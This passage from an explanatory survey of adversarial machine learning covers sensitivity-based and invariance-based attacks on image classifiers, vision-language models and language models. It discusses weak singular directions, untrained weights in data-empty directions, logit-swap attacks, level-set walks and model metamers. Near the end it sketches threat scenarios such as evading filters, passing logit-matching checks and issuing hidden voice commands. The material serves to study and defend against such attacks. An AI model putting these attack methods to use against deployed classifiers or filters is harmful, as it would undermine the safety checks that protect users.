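The compressibility study uses singular directions to describe how much a layer amplifies an attacker's change, while the vision-language study uses them to describe where the whole hidden vector ends up after the attack. An attack can use directions that early layers amplify strongly, and so move a hidden vector to a place where a later layer shrinks it.

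For example, suppose a layer multiplies a hidden vector's component along one direction by 10 and its component along a second, perpendicular direction by 0.001. The original hidden vector is (1, 1), with the amplified direction listed first.

| Hidden vector | Share of squared length along the weak direction | Length of the layer's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), original | 50% | 10 |
| (1, 3), more of the weak direction | 90% | 10 |
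| (0.33, 1), less of the strong direction | 90% | 3.3 |
| (1, 3), rescaled to the original length | 90% | 4.5 |

The second and third vectors point in the same direction, but only the third reduces the output. Adding length along the weak direction has almost no effect by itself. The attack has to change the strong component to get from the first vector to the third, so the change that reduces the output lies along the strong direction.

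The last row shows why the weak direction can still matter. Transformers usually rescale each token's vector before the feed-forward layers. If an attack adds a lot of length along a weak direction, the rescaling shrinks the other components, including those the layer would have amplified. The layer almost ignores the weak direction itself, but the direction still affects the output through the rescaling, so it is not a zero-response direction of the whole network.

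The attacker must also produce a large change in the hidden layer with a very small change to the image. A pixel change that the early layers filter out can't do this to first order. Successful attacks should therefore still line up with strong directions of the Jacobian from the pixels to the hidden layer, even if the hidden change they produce lies in a weak direction of the next weight matrix. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues don't measure that Jacobian.

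Some of the movement toward weak directions may be a side effect of disruption. Training adapts each layer to the vectors it usually receives, so ordinary vectors may have an unusually small share of their length along the weakest directions. Almost any large disturbance would then bring that share closer to chance, which for ten directions is 10 divided by the number of dimensions. Comparing attacked pictures with pictures containing heavy random noise would help test this.

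The evidence that weak directions cause the damage is stronger for Qwen2.5-VL, because the researchers also tried guiding its hidden vectors toward strong directions, which did only minor damage. However, they did not run this comparison on any other model, and they did not try random or intermediate directions. They also chose the layers by how well the attack worked on a small validation set, so the results may not describe typical layers.

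The number of weak directions doesn't clearly explain why the models differ in vulnerability. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues say Qwen2.5-VL is more vulnerable because it has the highest proportion of near-zero singular directions, but LLaVA-1.5 ranks first in their own results. The smallest singular value was below 0.001 in 27.7% of LLaVA-1.5's non-attention layers, 24.9% of Qwen2.5-VL's and 12.2% of Gemma 3's. A layer is counted if it has at least one such value, so these percentages don't show how many weak directions each layer has.

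A more direct test would raise the weak singular values while keeping the model's ordinary answers the same. If those values cause the vulnerability, the attack should become less effective. The researchers suggest controlling these directions as a possible defence, but they did not test it.

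## Why are directions absent from the training data open to attack?

Training changes a network's weights only in response to the training images. If those images have no component along some direction, training may leave the network's random initial sensitivity to that direction in place, and an attacker can exploit it. Such a direction is data-empty but not zero-response, because the model can still respond strongly to it. The attacks in this section are sensitivity-based, and most use an ℓ2 budget.

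### Weights that training never changes

Melamed and colleagues study a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons and no biases:

N(x) = Σ uᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · x).

The sign of N(x) is the predicted class. Each output weight uᵢ stays fixed at +1/√m or −1/√m, and gradient descent changes only the first-layer weights wᵢ, whose entries are initially drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1/d. The inputs have d dimensions, but all the data lie in a subspace P of dimension d − ℓ, so they don't vary along the ℓ directions perpendicular to P.

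The derivative of the loss with respect to wᵢ is the training input x multiplied by a number. Every x lies in P, so every update does too, and the part of wᵢ outside P keeps its initial value. For example, if a corner pixel is 0 in every training picture, every update to its weight is 0, and the weight keeps its random initial value. If an attacker brightens the pixel, the network multiplies the change by that random weight. Ordinary test pictures also have a 0 there, so the weight doesn't affect test accuracy.

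This argument holds only if the subspace passes through zero. A pixel that equals 1 in every picture doesn't vary, but its weight still changes during training because the weight acts like a bias term.

### How sensitive does the network remain?

Let x₀ be an input in P, and let k be the number of hidden neurons that are active there (those with wᵢ · x₀ ≥ 0). Melamed and colleagues prove that the part of the gradient of N outside P has a length of at least

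√(kℓ/(2md)),

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the random initial weights. The bound depends on the share of neurons that are active, k/m, and the share of directions that are empty, ℓ/d. The reason is that this part of the gradient is a sum of k leftover random vectors. Its typical length is √(kℓ/(md)), and the theorem allows for a value somewhat below that.

Suppose we treat all but the 216 highest-variance directions in CIFAR-10 as empty (ℓ = 2,856), and half the neurons are active. The bound is then about 0.48, so a linear estimate puts the decision boundary at most 2.1 away from an input whose output is 1. By comparison, a CIFAR-10 image whose pixel values have a typical size of 1 has a length of about 55.

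Variance along one of those 2,856 directions is on average about 250 times smaller than along one of the other 216, but it isn't zero, so training changes the weights there a little. The 0.48 figure is for a version of CIFAR-10 with the last 5% of the variance removed.

### One attack direction for every input

A large gradient doesn't guarantee that an attack succeeds, so Melamed and colleagues also construct one. They add up the leftover weight vectors of all neurons with a negative output weight and subtract those of all neurons with a positive one. Moving along the result lowers the output at any input in P, and moving the opposite way raises it. Only the sign and length of the attack depend on the input. If k′ active neurons have output weights that oppose the current prediction, the attack's length is at most

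8√2 × |N(x₀)| × (m/k′) × √(d/ℓ).

The theorem requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d), where ℓ is the number of empty directions, m is the number of hidden neurons, and d is the input dimension. At CIFAR-10's sizes, eight hidden neurons require 2,730 empty directions and nine require 3,180. Only 2,856 are available, so the theorem covers only networks with at most eight hidden neurons. The guarantee is weak even for eight. If two of them are active and oppose the prediction, the bound on the perturbation's length is 47 times the output, which is close to the length of the whole picture when the output is 1.

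Melamed and colleagues call the width condition a technical limitation of their proof, and a first-order estimate supports this view. A unit step along the shared direction changes the output by about (k/m)√(ℓ/d). With half the neurons active, the change is again about 0.48 at any width. The shared direction is then about 45 degrees from each input's own gradient outside P. Unless the step switches many neurons on or off, the distance to the boundary along this direction is therefore about twice the output, rather than 47 times.

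### Smaller initial weights and weight decay

If leftover weights cause the vulnerability, shrinking them should reduce it. With initial weights of standard deviation β, the gradient outside P is at most β√(2kℓ/m), with the same high probability. In the CIFAR-10 example, the standard choice of β = 1/√d gives a bound of 0.96. Choosing β = 1/(d√2) instead makes the bound 78 times smaller.

Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, also works. At each step of size η, a penalty of strength λ multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ, and the training data produce no gradient to offset this shrinkage. A 78-fold reduction takes about 4.36/(ηλ) steps, or about 87,000 if η is 0.1 and λ is 0.0005.

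Melamed and colleagues first tested both remedies on seven points along a line in the plane. After ordinary training, the boundary passed close to the points on either side of the line. The boundary was much farther away when the initial weights were a third of the usual size, or when training used weight decay. A five-layer network behaved similarly.

A larger experiment used a three-layer network on two datasets that are exactly low-dimensional: points on a sphere inside a 28-dimensional subspace of a 784-dimensional space, and MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. The researchers divided the initial first-layer weights by increasing factors and attacked 200 points with PGD. With smaller initial weights, unrestricted attacks and attacks outside the data subspace needed larger perturbations to succeed, while the perturbation size needed within the subspace hardly changed. This is good evidence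 for the mechanism, because the intervention affected just the directions that the theory predicts it should.

Weight decay may also explain an apparent counterexample. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed, the networks became insensitive to those frequencies, although leftover weights should have kept them sensitive. Weight decay is common in image training and would reduce that sensitivity. The theorem also doesn't cover these networks, because they were convolutional and their filters share weights across positions.

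### What happens if training continues?

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) object in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* that leftover weights stop mattering once training converges. With the logistic loss, the trained part of the weights grows without limit, so a fixed leftover part becomes a negligible share of the total. The boundary then moves farther from the data along the empty directions.

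But convergence is extremely slow. Raising the model's output on an input from 10 to 20 weakens that input's training signal by a factor of about 22,000. Haldar and colleagues accept that initial weights matter in practice, because training is always finite, but argue that something else is the main cause.

Their alternative involves directions along which the data varies between clusters but not within them. Suppose all pictures in one cluster have the same faint border, and all pictures in another have a slightly different one. The model learns to use the border because it differs between the clusters. The resulting weights act like extra biases on ordinary pictures, and an attacker can exploit them by changing the border.

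In the formal model, each cluster has a random offset spread over all D input dimensions, while the pictures within it vary along only d. Haldar and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network trained to convergence classifies typical new inputs correctly. They also prove that the smallest perturbation outside the d data directions that fools the network shrinks as D − d grows, and that it shrinks towards zero when measured in the ℓ∞ norm. The proof assumes nearly perpendicular cluster centres and very little noise. This weakness comes from offsets that are real evidence about the class in the training data, whereas Melamed's comes from random leftover weights.

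The gap between D and d is large for real images. Three estimators give local dimensions between 9 and 32 for CIFAR-10 and between 13 and 38 for MNIST. The CIFAR-10 estimates are far below 216 because a curved surface can have few dimensions near each picture and still extend in many directions overall. If the theorem carries over to images, raising their resolution without adding useful detail would make classifiers easier to attack.

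### Can symmetry fill the empty directions?

Adding transformed copies of the training images can let training adjust weights in directions that the original images didn't cover. Suppose the training set contains only (1, 0, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0, 0), one for each class. Gradient descent then changes only the first-layer weights on the first pixel. If we add every circular shift, each pixel is nonzero in some training image, so no first-layer weight keeps its initial value just because its input is always zero.

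This fills only the directions that the orbits span. A circular shift cannot create a frequency that a picture lacks, so shifted copies of low-frequency pictures leave the high frequencies empty. Filled directions can also be vulnerable. Training determines the weights along them but may reach a fragile solution, as it did with the shift-invariant networks that separated white and black dots by average brightness.

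Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested this on a dataset with exactly known symmetries, made of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Training the network on the transformation of each letter that it handled worst improved accuracy on new letters, especially with few training examples. But better coverage of the data did not protect the directions outside it. For every training method except adversarial training on pixel changes, adding more training letters lowered the test error but barely changed the success rate of pixel attacks.

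### Do attacks leave the data surface?

Many researchers assume that natural images lie on or near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the pixel space. Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary attacks move images off this surface almost at a right angle. In their tests on images of letters, the closest point on the surface to an attacked image was nearly always the original image.

Stutz and colleagues also found attacks that stay on the surface by changing the parameters of a model that generates the pictures. These attacks were harder to find and made recognisable changes, such as removing the tail of an 8. They succeeded more often when the ordinary test error was higher, so the researchers regard them as generalisation errors, meaning realistic pictures that the network gets wrong.

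Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* that training brings the boundary close to the data surface. In their account, the boundary first moves towards the surface as a whole. It then bends slightly around the training examples to put each one on the correct side, which leaves them all a short step, perpendicular to the surface, from another class. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary did fall quickly in the first few epochs and then level off.

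This doesn't contradict the proof that training leaves weights outside the data subspace unchanged, because the settings differ. In one of the synthetic demonstrations by Shamir and colleagues, the data lie on a plane where the third coordinate is always 0.5. Training changes the weights on that coordinate because it isn't zero, even though it never varies.

Shamir and colleagues measured the angle on real images by approximating the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture to a few numbers and reconstructs it. The first two columns of numbers below show the full length of a perturbation divided by the length of its part along the surface. The last column shows how much longer a perturbation had to be when it was restricted to the surface.

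| Dataset | Random perturbations | PGD attacks | Surface attack compared with unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.0 | 3.68 | 3.64 times as long |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.9 | 5.59 | 6.23 times as long |
| ImageNet | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.70 times as long |

Attacks are nearly perpendicular to the surface, but so are random perturbations, so the angle alone doesn't show that attacks favor directions off the surface. On MNIST and ImageNet, attacks lie along the surface more than expected by chance. The same caution applies to the letters, where the surface around each picture has about six dimensions out of 784, so a random perturbation would also be nearly perpendicular to it.

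The last column adds little independent evidence, because a flat boundary would make an attack along the surface longer by exactly the ratio in the previous column, and the two columns agree to within 12%. The simplest reading is that the networks are about as sensitive to a typical direction off the surface as to one along it, and there are 23 to 48 times as many directions off it. The networks would only need to have kept their sensitivity to the perpendicular directions, without being especially sensitive to them.

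But the autoencoders are crude. Shamir and colleagues report an average distance of 7.88 between CIFAR-10 pictures and their reconstructions, while an unrestricted attack has a length of about 0.3. The reported squared error implies a smaller distance of about 0.55, which is still longer than the attack.

### How much does an attacker lose by using only some directions?

Dohmatob and colleagues call a subspace viable for an attacker if, for most inputs, at least a fraction α of the gradient's length lies within it. They prove that a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input space almost always has an α close to √(k/d). For 2,856 of 3,072 dimensions, this is 0.96. So if a network's gradients have no particular relation to the data subspace, an attacker who uses only the directions absent from the data can still use almost all of the gradient's length.

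If a classifier's gradients change slowly and the budget ε is small enough, the fooling rate is at least the share of inputs whose output divided by the gradient's length is below αε/2, minus small corrections. If weight decay has removed the network's sensitivity to the empty directions, α is close to zero and the bound no longer guarantees that attacks will succeed. A subspace is open to attack because the network is still sensitive to changes within it, and the subspace's size matters only if that sensitivity remains.

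Another of their theorems doesn't use gradients but assumes that inputs are spread uniformly over a bounded decision region. If that region is a ball in 3,072 dimensions, moving every input by one tenth of the radius in any fixed direction puts at least 98% of them outside it. Real pictures clearly don't fill their decision regions this way, since random noise had to reach about 40% of a typical photograph's length as a vector to fool CaffeNet.

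Salvatore and colleagues study the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to the attacker's target class. For a CIFAR-10 class, this set can extend along about 3,060 of the 3,072 input dimensions, far more than real pictures of that class do. In high dimensions, almost any point is close to such a set. For example, a random point's distance to a flat 3,060-dimensional subspace is typically only 6% of its distance to a given point in that subspace. The paper calculates distances to ellipsoids, which are bounded, rather than to subspaces, but real class regions may have neither shape.

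### A perfect classifier that is easy to attack

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, study attacks that leave the true label alone by design. The true class depends on a weight vector w*, and the model has learned a vector w. An attack is "consistent" if it is perpendicular to w*, so that it doesn't change the true score at all. Let w⊥ be the part of w perpendicular to w*. With an ℓ2 budget ε, a consistent attack on x exists exactly when

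ε|w⊥| ≥ |w · x|.

The attacker can exploit only the difference in direction between w and w*, so if the two point in the same direction, no consistent attack exists at any budget.

For normally distributed inputs with covariance matrix Σ, the share of inputs open to a consistent attack is

2Φ(ε|w⊥|/√(wᵀΣw)) − 1,

where Φ is the normal distribution function. Suppose the true class depends only on the first of two coordinates, and the model has learned w = (0.5, 0.866). If both coordinates have variance 1, the model misclassifies a third of the inputs, and a consistent attack of length 0.3 exists for 20% of them all. If the second coordinate is always zero, the model classifies every input correctly, yet the share open to attack rises to 40%. The mistaken weight no longer causes errors, but it also no longer adds to the size of the model's scores, so more inputs lie close to the boundary.

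Vilucchio and colleagues found the same pattern when variance falls off gradually across many directions. For a given alignment with w*, models were more vulnerable when their mistaken weights lay in low-variance directions than in high-variance ones. More data improves the alignment, but under their assumptions even the best possible estimator never aligns perfectly with a finite amount of data per dimension.

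Extra parameters have mixed effects. In a second model, the classifier receives p features computed from a smaller number of hidden variables, and the attacker changes the hidden variables. Over a moderate range of p, adding features lowered the total error under consistent attacks, while the share of inputs classified correctly until attacked stayed flat or rose slightly. With extremely many features, both trends reverse. But this attacker is limited to changes that the hidden variables can produce, so the result doesn't cover attacks along directions absent from the data.

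## Can an attacker exploit what a model ignores?

An attacker can exploit a change that a model ignores if the change alters the correct answer. The attacks in the previous two sections changed a model's answer when it should have stayed the same. In an invariance-based attack, the attacker changes what the picture shows but the model's answer stays the same, so the ignored directions are the attack directions. "Ignored" here usually means that a finite and often very large change leaves the logits, or only the predicted label, the same.

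### Swapping the variables a network doesn't use

An ordinary network discards information at many of its layers, which makes it hard to find out what it ignores. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built an image classifier that discards nothing until the final step. It turns the d numbers of a picture into d output numbers, and running it backwards recovers the picture exactly. One output per class serves as a logit, and the classifier ignores the rest. On ImageNet, its error rate was 29.5%, compared with 28.7% for VGG-19 and 30.4% for ResNet-18.

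The attack combines the logits of one picture, A, with the unused variables of another, B, and runs the network backwards. Suppose a network turns two pixels (a, b) into a logit a + b and an unused variable a − b. Picture A = (3, 1) gives 4 and 2, and picture B = (0, 2) gives 2 and −2. Running the network backwards on A's logit of 4 and B's unused −2 gives the picture (1, 3), which has exactly the same logit as A.

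On MNIST and ImageNet, the combined pictures looked like B. A picture could clearly show one digit but have the same ten logits as a picture of another. An ImageNet picture's content could change completely while the probabilities for all 1,000 classes stayed the same. Some resemblance to B is unsurprising because nearly all the numbers come from B, but the combination could have produced a meaningless picture. The results usually looked fairly natural, with occasional coloured artefacts.

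The researchers also trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10. The network made no errors on 100,000 new points, yet the swap could move any inner point to the outer sphere without changing the prediction. A second classifier, trained only on the unused variables, also made no errors on new points and did not fail in this way, so the network already contained the information needed to resist the attack.

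A simpler classifier shows how far such an attack can move a point. It computes a point's length from every coordinate except the last, yet it can reach perfect test accuracy. With the original radii of 1 and 1.3, raising the last coordinate of a typical inner point from about 0 to 0.83 moves the point to the outer sphere without changing the prediction. The shortest route between the spheres is only 0.3, but moving along it would change the length the classifier computes.

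To check that invertibility wasn't responsible, the researchers attacked a ResNet152, an ordinary ImageNet network. They couldn't run it backwards, so they used 3,000 gradient steps to adjust each picture until its logits approximately matched those of a different picture. This attack also worked, but each search could succeed by making a small change to its starting picture, as an ordinary sensitivity-based attack does.

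### One wrong picture, two starting points

As noted earlier, a misread digit can count as either kind of adversarial example, depending on the starting picture. Jacobsen and colleagues state this as an identity that rests on four premises. Let x* be a picture that people read as a 3.

1. The model labels x* as a 5, so it is wrong.
2. There is a 3, x₁, that the model labels correctly. This makes x* a sensitivity-based example of x₁.
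3. There is a 5, x₂, that the model labels correctly. This makes x* an invariance-based example of x₂.
4. There is no limit on how far x₁ or x₂ may be from x*.

If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes that lead from x₁ and x₂ to x*, then x₁ + Δ₁ = x₂ + Δ₂ = x*. Any reasonably accurate model satisfies the second and third premises, so without a limit on the size of the changes, every misclassified picture with a valid label, including ordinary test errors, is both kinds of example. The identity involves only the endpoints, so the model's label can change on the way from x₂ to x*.

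The argument also applies only to labels. If "ignored" means that the logits stay the same, x₂ must have the same logits as x*, which the four premises don't guarantee. The swap attack is useful because it constructs pairs with identical logits.

A norm budget removes the fourth premise. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the starting pictures x₁ and x₂ is at most the length of Δ₁ plus the length of Δ₂. If both changes fit within a budget ε, the starting pictures are at most 2ε apart. So if correctly classified pictures of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, no picture can be both kinds of example within the budget.

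For example, suppose all pictures lie on a line, with a real 3 at −1, a real 5 at +1 and the true boundary at 0. If the model's boundary is at −0.9, a step of just over 0.1 turns the 3 into a sensitivity-based example. Turning the 5 into an invariance-based example takes a step of more than 1, because it has to cross the true boundary. If the attacker can move a picture by at most 0.5, only the first attack is possible. Moving the model's boundary to −0.2 makes the first attack's step eight times as long but doesn't change the second's.

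### Why does training leave evidence unused?

Networks usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Suppose every training picture contains two cues, each enough to identify the class. Once the network uses one cue to push the probability of the correct class close to 1, the loss is close to 0, and learning the other cue can barely reduce it further.

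Jacobsen and colleagues express this with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Write y for the label, s for the logits and n for the unused variables. Because the network is invertible, the information in the picture x splits into two parts:

I(y; x) = I(y; s) + I(y; n | s).

The last term measures what the unused variables add about the label once the logits are known. It is zero if the logits determine the label, even if the unused variables would determine it just as well. This was nearly the case on MNIST, where a classifier using only the unused variables had an error rate of 0.34%, compared with 0.39% for the logits.

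To measure the consequences, the researchers created shiftMNIST, which adds an artificial cue to handwritten digits. In one version, the position of a single pixel reveals the class during training, but the pixel is absent from the test pictures. In the other, each class has its own type of background texture during training, but the test pictures pair digits and textures at random.

| Network and loss | Error without the pixel cue | Error with random textures |
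|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.80% | 87.83% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| Invertible network, new loss | 34.73% | 59.99% |

All of these networks had error rates below 1% on pictures that still had the cue. Guessing among ten classes gives an error rate of about 90%, so the ResNet had learned almost nothing usable about digit shapes in the texture version.

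One training failure produces both kinds of adversarial example here. The pixel has so much influence because the network ignores the digit's shape. Removing the pixel changes the prediction but not the digit, so it is a single-pixel sensitivity-based attack. Replacing the digit while keeping the pixel would be an invariance-based attack on a network that relies on the pixel alone.

The new loss adds a second classifier that is trained to predict the label from the unused variables, and it trains the main network to make that classifier fail. Another term penalizes dependence between the logits and the unused variables. This moves evidence about the class into the logits. On ordinary MNIST, the swap attack then changed a digit's style but not its class, and the test error stayed at 0.38%.

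For the same invertible network, the new method's gain is 22 percentage points on the pixel version and 14 on the texture version. The paper reports an improvement of about 38 points on the pixel version, measured against the ResNet.

The separation of evidence was also incomplete. After the model was trained with the new loss, a classifier given only the unused variables was still right about 72% of the time on MNIST (a 27.7% error rate). The paper treats this as poor performance, but the accompanying theorem assumes that the unused variables contain no information about the label.

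The theorem is also too strong. It states that after an attacker changes the pictures, the logits contain as much information about the label as the original pictures did. But the assumptions allow an attacker to replace every picture with a blank one, which removes all information about the label. The proof supports the weaker but still useful conclusion that the logits contain all the information about the label that remains in the changed pictures.

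### Walking through a level set

The swap attack needs a special network, and the identity leaves open whether the region a model assigns to one class is connected. Balasubramanian and colleagues address both points with an algorithm that walks from a source picture, such as a goose, towards a target picture, such as a dog, while the model remains confident that it sees a goose. Each iteration has four steps:

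1. Compute the difference between the target and the current picture.
2. Remove the part of that difference that lies along the gradient of the loss for "goose".
3. Move 1% of the way along what remains, which is a zero-response direction of the loss.
4. Take a tiny step that raises the confidence again, changing each pixel value by at most 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The walk lasts up to 400 iterations and stops early if confidence falls more than 0.2 below its starting value. *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (2024) also follows null directions from point to point, but chooses among them at random instead of moving toward a target.

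The fourth step corrects for curvature and brings the final pictures much closer to their targets. For a standard ResNet-50, the root-mean-square difference per pixel value was 0.008 with this step and 0.093 without it. The reported distances imply that sources and targets started about 0.385 apart, so the zero-response steps alone covered roughly three quarters of the distance.

The researchers used about 1,000 ImageNet photographs as sources, with five targets each. They tested a ResNet-50 and DeiT-S (a small vision transformer), each with and without adversarial training at a budget of 4/255. The "largest change" is the biggest difference in any pixel value between the final picture and the target.

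| Network | Confidence in source | Difference from target | Largest change | Confidence on straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.99 | 0.008 | 0.046 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 0.88 | 0.029 | 0.746 | 0.93 |
| DeiT-S, standard | 0.85 | 0.011 | 0.116 | 0.94 |
| DeiT-S, adversarial | 0.76 | 0.046 | 0.821 | 0.73 |

For the standard ResNet-50, the final "goose" image differs from the dog photograph by an average of about two grey levels out of 255. It is both an invariance-based example far from the goose and a sensitivity-based example very close to the dog.

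The algorithm's geometry explains why the two descriptions are related. The third step can't move any further once the remaining difference from the target lies entirely along the gradient. Apart from the small corrections, the walk along ignored directions therefore ends at a point that differs from the target along the direction an ordinary attacker would use.

The model also stays confident along the straight line from the source to the walk's final picture, and its confidence drops quickly just beyond the end. In ordinary targeted attacks on 1,000 pairs of pictures, median confidence fell to almost zero somewhere on the line between the attacked picture and a real picture of the class it imitates. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the high-confidence region as star-shaped, with the source at the centre and a straight arm reaching towards each target they tried.

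The space between the arms isn't always part of the region. Over triangles formed by a source and two final pictures, the standard ResNet-50's average confidence was 0.56, compared with 0.83 for the adversarially trained version. The adversarially trained network's walks stopped farther from their targets, which tends to raise confidence, but this explains only part of the gap. When the researchers stopped the standard network's walks early, at a difference of 0.052, its triangle confidence was still only 0.70. DeiT-S's triangle confidence was lower with adversarial training (0.59) than without it (0.68), although its confidence in the sources also fell.

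### Metamers

Both methods so far steer towards a picture of another class. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) instead started from random noise and adjusted it until the activations it produced at a chosen stage of a network matched those of a natural picture or sound. They call the result a model metamer, after the term for physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart. Volunteers then sorted visual metamers into 16 categories or identified the spoken word in auditory ones.

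For all ten standard vision networks, human recognition of the metamers fell as the matched stage got deeper and was near chance at the last stages, although the networks still recognised them. Human recognition declined in the same way for two speech networks. Training without labels, or on pictures altered to reduce reliance on texture, didn't solve the problem.

Most late-stage metamers look or sound like noise, so they would fall into the formal definition's "garbage class" and would not count as invariance-based adversarial examples. They do show that a network accepts many inputs that people would not. This may be partly because the network is so easy to fool that the noise hardly had to change, as with the noise-based samples that Salvatore and colleagues studied.

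That would help explain why adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. Across 26 vision networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but most of this came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant (p = 0.099).

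Two modified versions of AlexNet separate adversarial robustness from metamer recognisability more clearly. One filters out fine detail before reducing resolution, and the other begins with a fixed model of the brain's primary visual cortex. They were equally robust to attacks, but the first had much more recognisable metamers.

Feather and colleagues explain this with two sets of inputs, those that people can't distinguish from the original and those that the network can't. The network resists sensitivity-based attacks if it labels everything in the first set correctly, and it passes the metamer test if people label everything in the second set correctly. Neither condition implies the other, so making a network less sensitive to meaningless changes doesn't necessarily make it more sensitive to meaningful ones.

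Much of the excess invariance is specific to individual networks. Other networks generally failed to recognise a standard ResNet-50's late-stage metamers, and the metamers that other networks did recognise were largely the ones that people recognised. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) uses this specificity to make metamers more recognisable, by matching several networks in turn. Combinations of robust transformers were an exception, as their metamers could look natural and still be hard to recognise.

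Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, extended the method to networks that process graphs, which are sets of linked items such as papers that cite each other. They found extreme invariance in several classic designs, and changes to architecture and training reduced it only partly. People can't easily compare graphs by eye, so the study used numerical similarity scores. These scores don't establish whether the altered graphs deserve different labels.

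These methods match activations only approximately. *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies tools that break a network's activations into simpler features. It argues that exact equality is too strict a test for continuous representations, and it counts a response as weak if the relative change falls below a threshold.

### Do language models ignore changes in meaning?

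Exact collisions like those of the swap attack almost never occur in language models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely produce different internal states at the last token, and the model uses that state to predict the next token. Prompts are separate points in a finite set, whereas pictures vary continuously, and a model maps prompts into a continuous space where two of them coincide only by accident.

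The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' states as a function of the model's weights. This function is so smooth that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance isn't zero. Random initial weights therefore avoid collisions with probability 1, and they show that gradient descent can't push the weights into the zero-volume set. No collisions appeared in billions of comparisons on six models.

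Different hidden states can lead a language model to the same answer. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) describes zero-response directions, along which a hidden state can move without changing the next-token scores, but there may be no edit to the text that moves the state along one. Excessive invariance in language models therefore usually means that the answer stays the same when the question's meaning changes.

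*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu et al., 2025) tested this with 158 pairs of simple text problems in Chinese. One original problem asks when two cars will meet if they drive towards each other from cities 300 km apart. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet. OpenAI's o1 scored 86.1 out of 100 on the original problems and 29.9 on the altered ones, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.5 to 22.7.

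When Yan and colleagues told the models that the problems were correct and should be read literally, o1's score on altered problems rose only to 41.0. This suggests that o1's errors didn't come only from taking the altered phrase for a typing error. But the scores count every wrong answer, including new mistakes, so they overstate how often a model repeated the old solution. They also come from models of early 2025, which current ones have far surpassed.

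*LastingBench* (2025) rewrote questions to contradict the originals and directly measured how often models still gave the original answers. The highest rate it found was 40%, for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, on questions from one dataset.

More recent evidence suggests that the problem persists. *MemoReason* (2026) replaces the names and other details in a document with fictitious ones. All nine models tested did significantly worse at reasoning questions when the replacement changed the correct answer. When the answer stayed the same, results ranged from a 6.0-point drop to a 1.5-point gain. Memorised facts therefore seem a more likely cause of the consistent drop than unfamiliar names alone.

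Training can also create this kind of invariance. Model editing changes a stored fact by adjusting a model's weights. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that after researchers edited models to say that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother language was English, the models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Editing the models with a negated statement had the same result.

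The evidence from hidden states is more favourable. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong, 2026) compared how a model's hidden state moves when a prompt is paraphrased and when its meaning changes. Changes in meaning moved it mostly outside the directions associated with paraphrasing, so the models do represent those changes internally. However, this separation may be partly due to chance. The study used far fewer paraphrases than there are hidden dimensions, so the paraphrase directions span only a small subspace, and a random movement would also lie mostly outside it.

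### When are large changes a security threat?

Jacobsen and colleagues support studying larger changes by citing security researchers who had criticised the usual focus on tiny ones as unrealistically narrow. Replacing a goose with a dog may still be a weak attack, because anyone who looks will see the dog. Jacobsen and colleagues also concede that, without a size limit, adversarial examples are hard to define as anything more than test errors.

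The size of a change matters only if someone compares the altered input with an original. Suppose an attacker wants to get a prohibited picture past a filter. The filter has no original to compare it with, so it doesn't matter whether the final picture is close to an allowed one. If the filter is easy to fool, the simplest attack is to change the prohibited picture slightly, and excessive invariance gives the attacker little extra. Excessive invariance becomes a separate threat when small, meaningless changes no longer work.

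Invariance also helps an attacker who needs an output to stay the same. Suppose a system approves a picture, stores its logits, and later accepts any picture with matching logits. An attacker who can compute the model's gradients could submit entirely different content and pass the check.

The size objection is weaker for text, because one word can reverse the meaning of a long document. If a model reviewing contracts treats an altered clause as the standard one, an attacker can exploit this with just a small edit to a familiar template, without access to the model's weights. The puzzle experiments make this risk plausible, but they didn't test contracts or deliberate attackers.

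An attacker could use even metamers that people can't recognise, as long as nobody needs to understand the input. For example, a noise-like sound that a speech model classifies as a chosen word could give a device a command that people nearby don't notice. Feather and colleagues didn't test devices, and the limited transfer between networks suggests that an attacker would usually need access to the exact model.

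## Does defending against small perturbations make a model ignore too much?

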